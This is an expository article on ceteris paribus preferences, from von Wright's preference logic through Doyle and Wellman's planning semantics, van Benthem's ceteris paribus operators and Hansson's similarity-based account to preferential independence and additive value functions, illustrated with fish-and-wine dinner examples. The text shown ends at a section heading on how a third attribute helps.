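# Ceteris paribus preferences and CP-nets: how "all else equal" depends on the choice of attributes

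## What does "I prefer this, all else equal" say?

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference is a preference for one property over another that applies only between cases alike in all other respects. People rely on this condition, usually without saying so, whenever they state a general taste, such as preferring a short commute to a long one or a cheap flight to an expensive one. Philosophers study such statements in preference logic, and decision analysts study them in the theory of utility functions over several attributes. Computer scientists use them to let people tell a machine what they want without ranking every possibility. The best-known tool for this is the CP-net (conditional preference network), a graphical notation that Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues set out in *CP-nets*.

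### Outcomes, orders and attributes

In decision theory, an outcome is one complete way things could turn out, as far as the decision maker cares. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. Suppose a diner cares only about whether the main course is fish or meat and whether the wine is white or red. The diner ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white. This diner prefers fish to meat and likes the wine to suit the food.

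A ranking of this kind is a preference order, a relation "at least as good as", written ≽. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. When A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the person strictly prefers A. When both hold, the person is indifferent. The order is complete if it relates every pair of outcomes in at least one direction, as it does for the four dinners, and partial if it leaves some pair unrelated. An indifferent diner has compared two meals and found them equally good, whereas a diner whose order leaves the two unrelated has no verdict on them. Wellman and Doyle assume a complete order. CP-nets assume only a partial one because, as Brafman and Domshlak explain in *Preference Handling*, a tutorial for people who build decision-support systems, casual users are unlikely to supply enough information to compare every pair, and the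 system often doesn't need it.

Each dinner has two attributes, main course and wine. An attribute is a feature that takes exactly one value in each outcome. The product of attributes is the set of all combinations of their values, so {fish, meat} × {white, red} has four members. The kitchen in this example can serve all four, but in other cases some combinations may be impossible. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to rank one at a time.

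So people talk about properties instead. In logic, a property becomes a proposition, which is the set of outcomes where it holds. "Fish" is the set containing fish with white and fish with red, and "white" contains fish with white and meat with white. The ranking compares single outcomes, so extending it to sets requires a rule. Logicians call this extension lifting.

### Why "every fish dinner beats every meat dinner" asks too much

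The simplest rule is that preferring a property means ranking every outcome that has it at least as high as every outcome that lacks it. Brafman and Domshlak report that this reading is called "totalitarian". The diner's preference for fish satisfies the rule because the diner ranks both fish dinners above both meat dinners. People sometimes mean this, as when someone says they prefer any vegetarian dish to any meat dish.

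People who say they prefer one thing to another usually don't mean that every outcome with the first is better than every outcome with the second. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room, but he did not mean that any round table, whatever its height, wood or price, would be better than any square one. Wellman and Doyle make the same point with the hungry monkey, a stock character of early planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas involve a very long wait or a fall on a banana peel, and many of these are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

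It is tempting to reply that this is loose talk, and that a careful speaker could keep the strong reading for the few properties that really do override everything else. That works for one property. It breaks down at two, as Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire*. Their "no tradeoffs" theorem takes several desires, each on the every-outcome reading, and assumes that they are logically independent, so that for any two of them some outcome satisfies one without the other, and the reverse. Three things follow:

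1. An outcome that satisfies all the desires is at least as good as any outcome that does not.
2. An outcome that satisfies at least one desire is at least as good as any outcome that satisfies none.
3. All outcomes that satisfy some desires and fail others are equally good.

Nobody would object to the first two. We can see where the third comes from by considering another guest, who wants fish and also wants white wine whatever the food. Fish with red must be at least as good as meat with white, since only the first dinner has fish. But meat with white must also be at least as good as fish with red, since only the meat dinner has white wine. The two dinners therefore tie, however much this guest cares about fish or about wine.

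With more desires, the proof needs one intermediate step. Let A and B be any two partial successes. A satisfies some desire p, and B fails some desire q. If p and q are the same desire, then A ≽ B. If they differ, independence guarantees an outcome C that satisfies q and fails p. Then A ≽ C because of p, C ≽ B because of q, and A ≽ B by transitivity. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives B ≽ A, so they tie.

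This leaves at most three levels: all desires satisfied, some satisfied, and none satisfied. With ten two-valued desires and all 1,024 combinations possible, 1,022 outcomes share the middle level, so satisfying nine desires ranks no higher than satisfying one. Reading "better" as strictly better throughout is worse, because the guest's two wishes would then contradict each other.

*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) restates the theorem with jobs. Suppose well-paid jobs are better than badly paid ones, and short hours are better than long hours. On the every-outcome reading, a well-paid job with long hours is exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. A job-seeker who adds that she prefers the well-paid one therefore contradicts herself, although in ordinary conversation she would only be telling us more about what she wants. A usable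 language for preferences has to let people add such details.

*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) defines eight ways of lifting an order from outcomes to propositions, and several weaken the rule by replacing "every" with "some". One requires only that for each red-wine dinner there be some white-wine dinner at least as good. The original diner then prefers white to red, because fish with white is the best of all the dinners. But that preference is no use when the diner is already having meat, because red is then better. If the rule requires only that some white-wine dinner beat some red-wine dinner, the diner prefers white to red, because fish with white beats fish with red, and also red to white, because meat with red beats meat with white.

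### Comparing like with like

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman keep the word "every" and cut down the pairs it applies to. A person prefers a property p, all else equal, when

ω ≽ ω′ for every outcome ω with p and every outcome ω′ without p that agree in everything else.

The preference is strict if at least one of these comparisons is strict. The residual is everything in an outcome's description other than the attribute being compared. Wellman and Doyle observe that the residual can sometimes make a goal irrelevant, by leaving the agent indifferent to it, but can never reverse the preference.

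For the four dinners the rule leaves two comparisons for each attribute:

| Same in both dinners | Comparison | Better dinner |
|---|---|---|
| White wine | fish or meat | fish |
| Red wine | fish or meat | fish |
| Fish | white or red | white |
| Meat | white or red | red |

The diner prefers fish to meat with either wine, and so prefers fish to meat, all else equal. The diner has no such preference between the wines, and can truthfully say only "white if I'm having fish, red if I'm having meat". Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer whose order has the same structure, from best to worst: cheap Toyota, cheap BMW, expensive BMW, expensive Toyota. The buyer wants a low price whatever the brand, but prefers the Toyota when the price is low and the BMW when it is high.

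This rule allows trade-offs again. For the guest who wants fish and white wine, it ranks fish with white highest and meat with red lowest. It doesn't rank fish with red against meat with white, so the guest can prefer either. Doyle and colleagues prove the general version for desires that concern separate matters. An outcome is at least as good as any other that differs from it only by failing some of the desires it satisfies. For any two outcomes not related in this way, some preference order compatible with the desires ranks the first strictly above the second, and another ranks the second strictly above the first. The job-seeker can add her remark about money without contradiction.

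A preference read as "all else equal" carries much less information than one read as covering every outcome. With ten two-valued attributes, the every-outcome reading of a single preference covers 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, and the all-else-equal reading covers 512. "Fish over meat, all else equal" is true both of the diner, who would take any fish dinner over any meat dinner, and of someone who ranks meat with white wine above fish with red but prefers fish whenever the wine is the same. Brafman and Domshlak call this probably the most conservative natural interpretation of a general preference, and count that in its favour, because a system that adopts it is unlikely to draw conclusions its user did not authorize. That seems right for a system acting on someone else's behalf, though it will often need more information from the user before it can choose.

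"Ceteris paribus" also commonly means "all else being normal", which Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish from "all else being equal". Their example is a person who prefers red wine to white unless fish is served. If meals without fish are the normal ones, this person prefers red in the normality sense, which ignores meals with fish. In the equality sense, the claim that they prefer red is false, because they would have to prefer it with fish too. The rule above and CP-nets use the equality sense.

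### From the logic of "better" to planning programs

The study of how preferences are structured goes back to Book III of Aristotle's *Topics*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but complete logical systems are recent. Sören Halldén published *On the Logic of "Better"* in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright published *The Logic of Preference* in 1963. Von Wright made the all-else-equal condition part of the logic, with a rule that holds every unmentioned circumstance constant. In *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), he called such preferences "holistic" and complained that logicians still agreed on little about the basic laws of preferring. He thought this was partly because they conflated several concepts of preference.

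Computer scientists came to the idea from a different problem, which was how to define goals for planning programs. In the programs of the time, a goal was a condition that each possible state of the world either satisfied or did not. Wellman and Doyle objected that this gives a program no basis for choosing between plans when all of them reach the goal or when none does. Many programmers used numerical scoring functions to make these choices, but had no principled way to justify them. Wellman and Doyle proposed to treat preferences over outcomes as fundamental and to define a goal as a proposition that the agent prefers to its opposite, all else equal. An agent can then have many goals and still care which ones it achieves when it can't achieve them all.

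The definition also cast doubt on a routine programming practice. Planners commonly split a joint goal into parts and pursued each part separately. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman give an ordering for which this fails, which can be illustrated with a traveller booking a trip. The traveller most prefers to book both a flight and a hotel, then to book neither and stay at home, then to book only a flight, and least of all to book only a hotel. Booking both is a goal, but neither booking is a goal by itself, because each improves things only if the other is also made. A program that pursues the two separately may book a flight without a hotel, which the traveller likes less than staying at home.

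All of this assumes that we can tell when two outcomes agree in everything else. Doyle and Wellman acknowledge that their early definition of preference was very close to von Wright's, but say that he had neither uncovered nor addressed the difficulties in saying what "all else" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) treats this as the core problem of the subject, with the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned and the white is not. That case counts against his preference only if "poisoned" is not among the things to hold equal. The dinners seemed to avoid the difficulty because main course and wine were the only attributes listed, but another diner might describe the same four meals by their main course and by whether the wine suits it. For that diner, the meal that differs from fish with white only in its main course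 is meat with red.

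## What counts as "everything else"?

If we change only the main course in a dinner of fish with white wine, we get meat with white on one description of the dinners and meat with red on the other. So we need to know which pairs of outcomes a preference compares before we can say whether it holds all else equal. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson 2010) puts the main theories into a common form that isolates this question. In each theory, "p is better than q" is a claim about pairs of outcomes in which one has p without q and the other has q without p. The theories differ in which of these pairs count as alike in all other respects.

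The words "without q" and "without p" are there because people often compare things that can occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of preferring a dog to a cat. This could mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog or, for someone who already has a cat, preferring both animals to the cat alone. Preference logicians have mostly adopted the first reading.

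The sentence "a wine that suits the food is better than one that doesn't" is true or false of the diner depending on what has to be the same in the two dinners being compared. The diner ranks the four dinners, from best to worst, as fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, and meat with white. White suits fish and red suits meat. If the main course has to be the same, the sentence is true, because fish with white ranks above fish with red and meat with red ranks above meat with white. If nothing has to be the same, it is false, because fish with red, an unsuitable pairing, ranks above meat with red, a suitable one.

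### Holding fixed whatever the sentence leaves out

Von Wright worked with atomic sentences, such as "the main course is fish", and compounds formed from them with "and", "or" and "not". For him, keeping unmentioned circumstances constant meant holding fixed every atomic sentence that does not occur in the comparison. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate this rule with a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. These preferences are compatible because the first does not mention boots, so it compares the raincoat and umbrella only when the person has boots with both or with neither.

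Von Wright did not define this condition by reference to outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his logic was a technique for rewriting preference statements until one could see whether they had to be true. The rewriting rested on five principles, and the one that expresses the all-else-equal condition has the name "amplification". Let r be any atomic sentence that occurs in neither p nor q. Then "p is better than q" is equivalent to the following two statements taken together:

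- "p and r" is better than "q and r";
- "p and not r" is better than "q and not r".

Repeating this for every such r turns a general preference into a set of comparisons between complete outcomes. For the guest who wants fish and also wants white wine whatever the food, "fish is better than meat" becomes two comparisons: fish with white over meat with white, and fish with red over meat with red. "White is better than red" becomes fish with white over fish with red, and meat with white over meat with red. It follows that fish with white is better than meat with red, because fish with white beats fish with red, which beats meat with red. Von Wright's technique is to expand statements in this way and then look for such chains.

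The rule's weakness is that it depends on wording. Someone might rank meat with white wine above fish with red, but prefer fish whenever the wine is the same. By von Wright's rule, this person prefers fish to meat. If we replace "fish" with "fish with white, or fish with a wine other than white", the new phrase is true of exactly the same dinners, but it mentions white wine, so the rule no longer holds the wine fixed. Fish with red now has to beat meat with white, which it doesn't, so under this wording the person does not prefer fish to meat.

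A related limitation of amplification is that r has to be atomic. Suppose someone prefers fish to meat, all else equal, at a restaurant that also serves coffee and brandy. Amplifying by "there is coffee" gives the harmless result that fish with coffee is better than meat with coffee. Amplifying by "there is coffee or brandy" gives a statement that mentions both drinks, so neither is held constant. It then implies that fish with coffee alone is better than meat with coffee and brandy, and someone who loves brandy may well disagree. Logicians normally expect a law that holds for atomic sentences to hold when compound sentences replace them. Amplification does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason few later axiomatic systems include it, although many include von Wright's other four principles.

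Both problems arise because von Wright defines "all else" by syntax, which Doyle and Wellman criticize. They add that without a stronger notion of sameness, his logic supports only the simplest inferences, essentially the ones he presented himself. The rule also needs a product of attributes. Each atomic sentence is treated as an attribute with two values, true and false, and amplification assumes that r and "not r" can each accompany p and q.

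### Holding fixed whatever the sentence does not depend on

Doyle and colleagues removed the dependence on wording by defining the support of a sentence as the smallest set of atomic sentences that determines its truth value. "Fish with white, or fish with a wine other than white" mentions the wine, but its truth depends only on the main course, so its support is "fish" alone. Two outcomes are equivalent modulo a sentence if they agree on every atomic sentence outside its support. A sentence p is desired over a sentence q if every outcome with p and not q is at least as good as every outcome with q and not p that agrees with it on all the atomic sentences irrelevant to both. Under this definition, logically equivalent sentences always get the same verdict.

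The dinner example has two atomic sentences, "fish" and "white". A dinner has meat if "fish" is false, and red wine if "white" is false.

| Is it better that … | Support | Stays fixed | Comparisons for this diner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the main course is fish? | fish | the wine | fish wins with white and with red | yes |
| the wine is white? | white | the main course | white wins with fish, red wins with meat | no |
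| the wine suits the food? | fish, white | nothing | each suitable dinner against each unsuitable one; meat with red loses to fish with red | no |

The last row looks wrong. At any given meal this diner would switch from an unsuitable wine to a suitable one, yet under the definition the diner does not prefer suitable wine, all else equal. This is because suitability depends on both atomic sentences, which leaves nothing to hold fixed. If the atomic sentences had been "fish" and "the wine suits the food", suitability would have been its own support, the main course would have stayed fixed, and the verdict would have been yes. So using support makes the verdict independent of how we phrase a preference in a given vocabulary, but the verdict still depends on which sentences the vocabulary treats as atomic.

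Within a fixed vocabulary, the definition supports a good deal of reasoning. Doyle and colleagues prove, for instance, that if two desires have no atomic sentence in common in their supports, then satisfying at least one of them is also a desire. Von Wright's amplification also becomes a theorem, under certain conditions. If p is desired over q both with r and without r, then p is desired over q, provided that r's support is disjoint from theirs. To infer the preference with r added from the general preference, they require p, q and r to have disjoint supports and r to be a conjunction of atomic sentences and their negations. The requirement that r be a conjunction matters because "coffee and no brandy" can be true in only one way, so it is true in the same way on both sides of the comparison, while "coffee or brandy" can be true in three ways, so the two sides may differ.

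This theory still relies on a product of attributes. An outcome is an assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence. The basic definition covers all such assignments, though a restricted version leaves out the impossible ones.

### Making sameness an assumption

Three years later Doyle and Wellman stopped trying to derive sameness from atomic sentences and took it as a primitive notion. They used equivalence relations, which sort outcomes into groups so that each outcome belongs to exactly one group. A contextual equivalence is a function that assigns an equivalence relation to every set of propositions. Outcomes in the same group count as alike apart from the matters that those propositions concern. The definition of "p over q" then reads:

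p is over q if ω ≽ ω′ whenever

1. ω satisfies p and not q,
2. ω′ satisfies q and not p, and
3. ω and ω′ are equivalent relative to the two propositions "p and not q" and "q and not p".

The effect of the third condition depends on how the relation groups outcomes. If every outcome is in a group of its own, there is nothing to compare, so p is preferred to q and q to p for any p and q. If all outcomes are in one group, we return to the every-outcome reading, which rules out trade-offs. Between these extremes, larger groups require more comparisons, which makes a preference harder to satisfy.

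Doyle and Wellman show that p can be over q, and q over r, without p being over r, even though the ranking of outcomes is transitive. In their example, a restaurant serves only two dinners, fish with white wine and meat with white wine. The diner prefers the fish, and the dinners count as alike apart from the main course. Let N be a proposition that is true in no outcome. Then "meat" is over N and N is over "fish", because there are no outcomes where N is true to compare with either dinner. But "meat" is not over "fish".

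It would be easy to dismiss this as a trick with an impossible proposition. However, the same gap can open between ordinary properties. Suppose that someone choosing extras for a meal prefers salad to cheese and cheese to coffee, all else equal. To show that this person prefers salad to coffee, we need one chain of comparisons for meals without cheese and another for meals with it:

- salad alone ≽ cheese alone ≽ coffee alone;
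- salad and cheese ≽ salad and coffee ≽ cheese and coffee.

Each chain passes through an intermediate outcome. If the restaurant never serves cheese alone, the chain for meals without cheese breaks, and the person can prefer coffee alone to salad alone. Doyle and colleagues had proved that transitivity holds for atomic sentences and their negations when every combination of truth values is an outcome. If any combination is missing, transitivity is not guaranteed. Doyle and Wellman say that transitivity needs enough outcomes, "real or fictitious", to work through.

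The product of attributes is a special case in Doyle and Wellman's theory. When we describe dinners by main course and wine, the relation for "fish" groups dinners with the same wine, and the relation for "white" groups dinners with the same main course. Doyle and Wellman give three properties that make a contextual equivalence behave this way, and they call one with all three "cartesian".

- *Additive.* To get the relation for two sets of propositions together, we chain steps from the relations for each. Fish with white leads to meat with white by a change of main course, and from there to meat with red by a change of wine. So all four dinners are alike relative to "fish" and "white" together.
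- *Supported.* Every relation comes from chaining steps from a stock of basic relations. For the dinners, the basic steps are changing the main course and changing the wine, and these do the work of the attributes.
- *Separated.* Two propositions are orthogonal if no two different outcomes are equivalent relative to each of them. One proposition is relevant to another if its relation groups an outcome where the other is true with an outcome where the other is false. In a separated equivalence, propositions are orthogonal exactly when they are irrelevant to each other. "Fish" and "white" pass this test. No two different dinners share both their wine and their main course, and changing the main course while keeping the wine never makes a white wine red.

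A contextual equivalence can be perfectly usable without being cartesian. Suppose that the diner compares fish with meat while keeping the wine the same, and compares suitable with unsuitable wine while keeping the main course the same. "Fish" and "suitable" are then orthogonal, but changing the main course while keeping the wine always changes whether the wine suits, so "fish" is relevant to "suitable". The equivalence is not separated. Even so, both "fish over meat" and "suitable over unsuitable" are true of the diner, and between them they yield the entire ranking:

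fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white.

The outer comparisons come from the preference for suitable wine and the middle one from the preference for fish. These two sentences do not give all three comparisons under either of the earlier descriptions. If the attributes are main course and wine, the sentence about suitability is false. If they are main course and suitability, both sentences are true, but they leave fish with red wine and meat with red wine uncompared.

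Without a cartesian equivalence, we lose some convenient inferences. Doyle and Wellman report that in the cartesian case, if p is preferred to q both when r holds and when it doesn't, then p is preferred to q, as long as p and q are orthogonal to r. They also report that, for suitably independent propositions, combining goals by "and" or "or" gives further goals, and anything preferred to a goal is a goal. They leave the proofs to a longer paper.

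### Saying what stays equal

A contextual equivalence sits in the background. Two people can utter the same sentence with different standards of sameness in mind, and nothing in the sentence will show it. Van Benthem and colleagues bring the standard into the sentence itself. Their logic has an operator written ⟨Γ⟩, where Γ (gamma) is a set of sentences whose truth values have to stay the same. The truth condition for its "at least as good" version is:

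The formula ⟨Γ⟩≤ φ is true at an outcome w if some outcome v is at least as good as w, agrees with w on every sentence in Γ, and makes φ true.

A second version requires v to be strictly better than w, and a third requires only that v agree with w on Γ. Let Γ contain only the sentence "the main course is fish". At fish with red, fish with white is a strictly better outcome that has white wine and agrees on Γ. At meat with red there is no such outcome, because the only white-wine dinner with the same main course is worse.

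We can use these operators to define preferences between properties. Over a complete order, p is better than q with Γ fixed if every outcome with p is better than every outcome with q that agrees with it on Γ. Whether the diner prefers a suitable wine now depends on what is fixed. With the main course fixed, the diner does. With the colour of the wine fixed, the diner doesn't, because they prefer fish with red to meat with red. The diner also doesn't prefer a suitable wine when nothing is fixed.

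Game theorists rely on a condition of this kind, though they don't usually call it ceteris paribus. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do strictly better by switching strategy while the others kept theirs. For each player, van Benthem and colleagues put the other players' strategies into Γ and require that no outcome agreeing with the present one on Γ be strictly better for that player. Here the rules of the game determine what "all else" is.

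Γ can contain any sentences, atomic or compound, and they need not be independent of one another. The theory groups outcomes by which sentences in Γ they make true, and it still works if some combinations never occur. It therefore needs a set of sentences but not a product of attributes.

An explicit list also helps when an attribute has more than two values. To add rosé to the menu, Bienvenu and colleagues would use one atomic sentence for each wine and require that exactly one of them be true. If we then applied von Wright's rule to "white is better than not white", the truth values of "red" and "rosé" would both have to stay fixed. But a dinner can't switch to or from white wine without changing one of them, so there would be no pairs to compare and the preference would hold trivially. In Bienvenu and colleagues' simplified version of the logic, we can instead say that white is better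 than red with the main course fixed. The same notation can express von Wright's rule, the rule based on support, and each line of a CP-net's preference tables.

Making Γ explicit shows how an argument about preference can go wrong when what is held equal changes between the premises and the conclusion. Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, imagine someone who prefers white wine to red. It does not follow that this person would rather drink white wine while someone beats them with an iron bar than red wine while reading on their deck. The same shift is less obvious in the inference from "white is better than red" to "white is better than red on the deck", which fails even though red on the deck is one way of having red. Because the conclusion mentions the deck, von Wright's rule no longer keeps the deck fixed, and white indoors must be compared with red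 on the deck.

Van Benthem and colleagues found that transitivity has the same weakness. It holds if Γ stays the same throughout and the property in the middle occurs in at least one outcome. It can fail if each statement has its own Γ, made up of the sentences it doesn't mention. They also checked von Wright's other principles with a fixed Γ and found that amplification is valid, as is the rule that anyone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to each. Von Wright complained of disagreement about the laws of preference, and some of it may come from arguments in which "all else" changes partway through.

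### Which laws can be written down?

To axiomatize a logic is to give axioms and rules from which one can derive everything that is valid in it. Van Benthem and colleagues did this for their logic on the condition that Γ is always finite. The finite case is manageable because we can remove sentences from Γ one at a time. The sentence ⟨Γ and A⟩φ, which holds A fixed along with everything in Γ, is equivalent to

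(A and ⟨Γ⟩(A and φ)) or (not A and ⟨Γ⟩(not A and φ)).

In words, either A is true here and we look for a φ-outcome where A is still true, or A is false here and we look for one where A is still false. Repeating this step removes every sentence from Γ and leaves an ordinary logic of "better" with no all-else-equal clause. A finite Γ is therefore an abbreviation, but a useful one, because holding ten independent sentences fixed would otherwise mean writing out 1,024 cases.

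Seligman and Girard point out that "everything else" is seldom a finite list. In a language with infinitely many atomic sentences, von Wright's rule holds all but a few of them fixed, which is still infinitely many. For unrestricted sets they show that no system of axioms and finite rules can derive every consequence of every set of premises. Their argument uses the following premises about an outcome w and the outcomes that are at least as good as it:

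- every atomic sentence is true at w;
- every atomic sentence is true at all the outcomes at least as good as w;
- q is true at one of those outcomes;
- q is true at none of those outcomes that agree with w on all atomic sentences.

These premises cannot all be true, because together they make all these outcomes agree with w on every atomic sentence. But any finite selection of them leaves out some atomic sentence r. The outcome where q is true could then differ from w on r, so the selection is consistent. A proof can use only finitely many premises, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them.

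This does not rule out a weaker goal, a system that derives every sentence that is valid without premises. Seligman and Girard provide one for the part of the logic in which each Γ contains either finitely many atomic sentences or all but finitely many, which is enough for von Wright's preferences. They conjecture that no such system exists for the whole logic, and in 2025 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed the axiomatization of arbitrary infinite sets as an open problem.

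Their other proposal weakens the role of Γ by making agreement on Γ necessary, but not sufficient, for outcomes to count as alike. This version has a simple and complete set of axioms, even for infinite Γ. However, Γ no longer determines what "all else" means. It only limits a relation of sameness that comes from outside the sentence, much as in Doyle and Wellman's theory.

### When nothing matches exactly

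All of these standards require exact agreement on something, but ordinary comparisons are often looser. Hansson's remark about round and square tables, for example, concerned tables that do not differ *significantly* in other ways. Suppose a shop's round tables cost 500 and 700 euros and its square ones 510 and 690. No round table matches a square one in price, so under a rule requiring exact agreement there would be nothing to compare, and "round is better than square" and "square is better than round" would both be true.

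*What is ceteris paribus preference?* (Hansson 1996) gives a format that can handle such cases. It begins with a set of contextually complete alternatives. There must be at least two, each must be consistent, and if one contains a sentence, every other must contain that sentence or its negation. Each alternative therefore settles every question under consideration, but not every question that could be asked. For the diner, four alternatives that specify only the food and the wine are enough.

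A representation function f then selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to comparing p with q. By definition, p is at least as good as q if A is at least as good as B for every pair ⟨A, B⟩ that f selects. The pairs need not come from sorting alternatives into groups. One option in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* is to base f on similarity, so that it selects the pairs that are most alike. In the shop, such a function could match the table at 500 euros with the one at 510, and the table at 700 with the one at 690. An equivalence relation is poorly suited to this kind of matching because it is transitive. If 500 counts as the same as 510, 510 as the same as 520, and so on, then 500 counts as the same as 700.

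Hansson also revises the rule of comparing p without q to q without p, which fails when one proposition entails the other. Bienvenu and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather work hard and earn a lot of money than work hard. Applying the rule would require an outcome in which this person works hard and earns a lot but does not work hard. Hansson's version drops "without q" whenever p entails q, so it compares working hard and earning a lot with working hard and not earning a lot, which is surely what the speaker meant.

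A representation function needs no product of attributes, but a measure of similarity may depend on them anyway. Somebody has to decide whether a table that is two centimetres taller is more or less like the original than one that costs 20 euros more. Likewise, somebody has to decide whether fish with white wine is more like fish with red, which has the same food, or meat with white, which has the same wine. The diner prefers a suitable wine if sharing the food counts for more, because the most similar pairs then keep the main course fixed, but not if sharing the wine counts for more.

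### Where the standard comes from

The four dinners suggest that even a better theory could not work out the standard of sameness from just the outcomes and the person's ranking of them. The dinners and the diner's ranking stay the same whether we describe the dinners by main course and wine or by main course and suitability, but the verdict on suitable wine changes. So the verdict depends on something further, which each of these theories takes as an input. Von Wright and the 1991 theory get it from a list of atomic sentences. The later theories take it more directly, as an equivalence relation for each context, a set of sentences or a function that selects pairs.

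A product of attributes is one way to supply the standard, and its main advantage is that it leaves little to specify. Four dinners give 25 pairs of non-overlapping propositions that are each true of at least one dinner, and a contextual equivalence may assign a different standard to every pair. Ten two-valued attributes produce 1,024 outcomes, and the number of such pairs then has 489 digits. Nobody could specify a standard for each pair, but the ten attributes determine them all, because any attribute that a comparison does not depend on stays fixed.

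## When can attributes be valued separately?

Choosing ten two-valued attributes determines what to hold fixed in every comparison, but leaves 1,024 outcomes to rank. Assigning a number to each value of each attribute, then scoring each outcome by adding up its numbers, would be far less work. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes this additive model as the most widely used and studied model of preference. It can only work for someone whose preferences among one attribute's values stay the same when the other attributes change.

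### From single statements to independence

A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of its values, with the others held fixed, is the same whatever those fixed values are. Let y and y′ be two combinations of values for the attributes in the set, and z and z′ two combinations for the rest. The condition is that, for all such combinations,

(y, z) ≽ (y′, z) if and only if (y, z′) ≽ (y′, z′).

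*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) expresses the same idea as an invariance. When two outcomes share some values, replacing those values with the same new ones in both outcomes does not change how the outcomes compare.

For the four dinners, main course is preferentially independent of wine, but wine is not independent of main course, because the diner's choice of wine depends on the food. Independence can therefore hold in only one direction. In *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003) use food and wine to warn that independence is often false, although analysts of multi-criteria decisions almost universally accept it. Their other example is a person who likes variety, and so prefers steak tomorrow if they have pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they have steak today. They report that many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes.

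Preferential independence is a stronger condition than a single ceteris paribus statement such as "fish over meat, all else equal." It requires the preference between every pair of main courses to be the same with either wine. If the kitchen adds pasta, that includes fish against pasta and meat against pasta. Independence is also stricter about ties. Suppose a guest prefers fish to meat with white wine and is indifferent between them with red. "Fish over meat, all else equal" is true of this guest, since the wine never reverses the preference. But main course is not independent of wine, because meat is at least as good as fish with red and worse with white.

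Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every set of them is preferentially independent of the rest. This can fail even when each single attribute is preferentially independent of the others. In *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, Bergstrom describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she also gets ten gallons of fuel, but prefers the bicycle if she gets none. Her preferences over cars and bicycles together depend on the fuel, even if she always prefers more of each of the three goods, all else equal. With only two attributes, independence of each one is enough, because the single attributes are the only sets to check.

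### Why independence is not enough for two attributes

A person's preferences are additive if there are functions v₁, …, vₙ, one for each attribute, such that

x ≽ y if and only if v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

Additive preferences are always mutually preferentially independent, because a value that two outcomes share adds the same number to both sums and cancels. The preferences over the four dinners therefore can't be additive, since white would have to score higher than red for the fish dinners and lower than red for the meat dinners.

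The converse fails for two attributes. Consider a guest at a restaurant that offers three grades of food and three of wine, and who ranks the nine possible meals as follows, with 9 the best:

| | Simple wine | Good wine | Excellent wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple food | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Good food | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Excellent food | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so this guest always wants better wine and better food, and each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. Yet no sum of separate values reproduces the ranking. To see why, take three of the guest's preferences:

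- simple food with excellent wine (5) beats excellent food with simple wine (4);
- good food with simple wine (3) beats simple food with good wine (2);
- excellent food with good wine (8) beats good food with excellent wine (7).

The three winning meals contain each grade of food once and each grade of wine once, and so do the three losing meals. Any additive scoring therefore gives both sets the same total, which is impossible if each winner scores higher than the meal it beats.

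We can also see this by comparing upgrades. If values add, the first preference means that upgrading from simple to excellent is worth more for wine than for food. The second means that the first step, from simple to good, is worth more for food. The remaining step, from good to excellent, must then be worth more for wine, but the third preference means that it is worth more for food.

The condition that this guest violates is double cancellation. For any values a, b and c of one attribute and p, q and r of the other, it requires that

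if (a, p) ≽ (b, q) and (b, r) ≽ (c, p), then (a, r) ≽ (c, q).

The name "double cancellation" comes from adding the two inequalities that the premises imply, which cancels the numbers for b and p. According to *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* (1988), a three-by-three table is additive if and only if it satisfies independence and passes a single test of double cancellation. Of the 42 strict rankings of nine meals that rise along every row and column, six fail the test.

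Larger tables need further conditions of the same kind, each with a longer list of comparisons in which every value appears equally often among the winners and the losers. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no finite list of such conditions covers tables of every finite size. Even the five-by-five case was an open problem until Ng reported the simplest sufficient set in *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement*. Any particular table is easier to check, because each preference is a linear inequality in the unknown values. A standard linear programming routine will either find numbers that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist.

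Preferences can fail to be additive even when the attributes have more than three grades. Bergstrom gives an example with two goods in any quantities x and y, ranked by x + y + xy², so that more of either good is always better. The bundles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. Double cancellation would then make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but they score 7 and 8, so these preferences are not additive. The formula (1 + x)(1 + y) does describe additive preferences, although it is not written as a sum, because its logarithm is a sum and ranks all bundles in the same order.

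### How a third attribute helps
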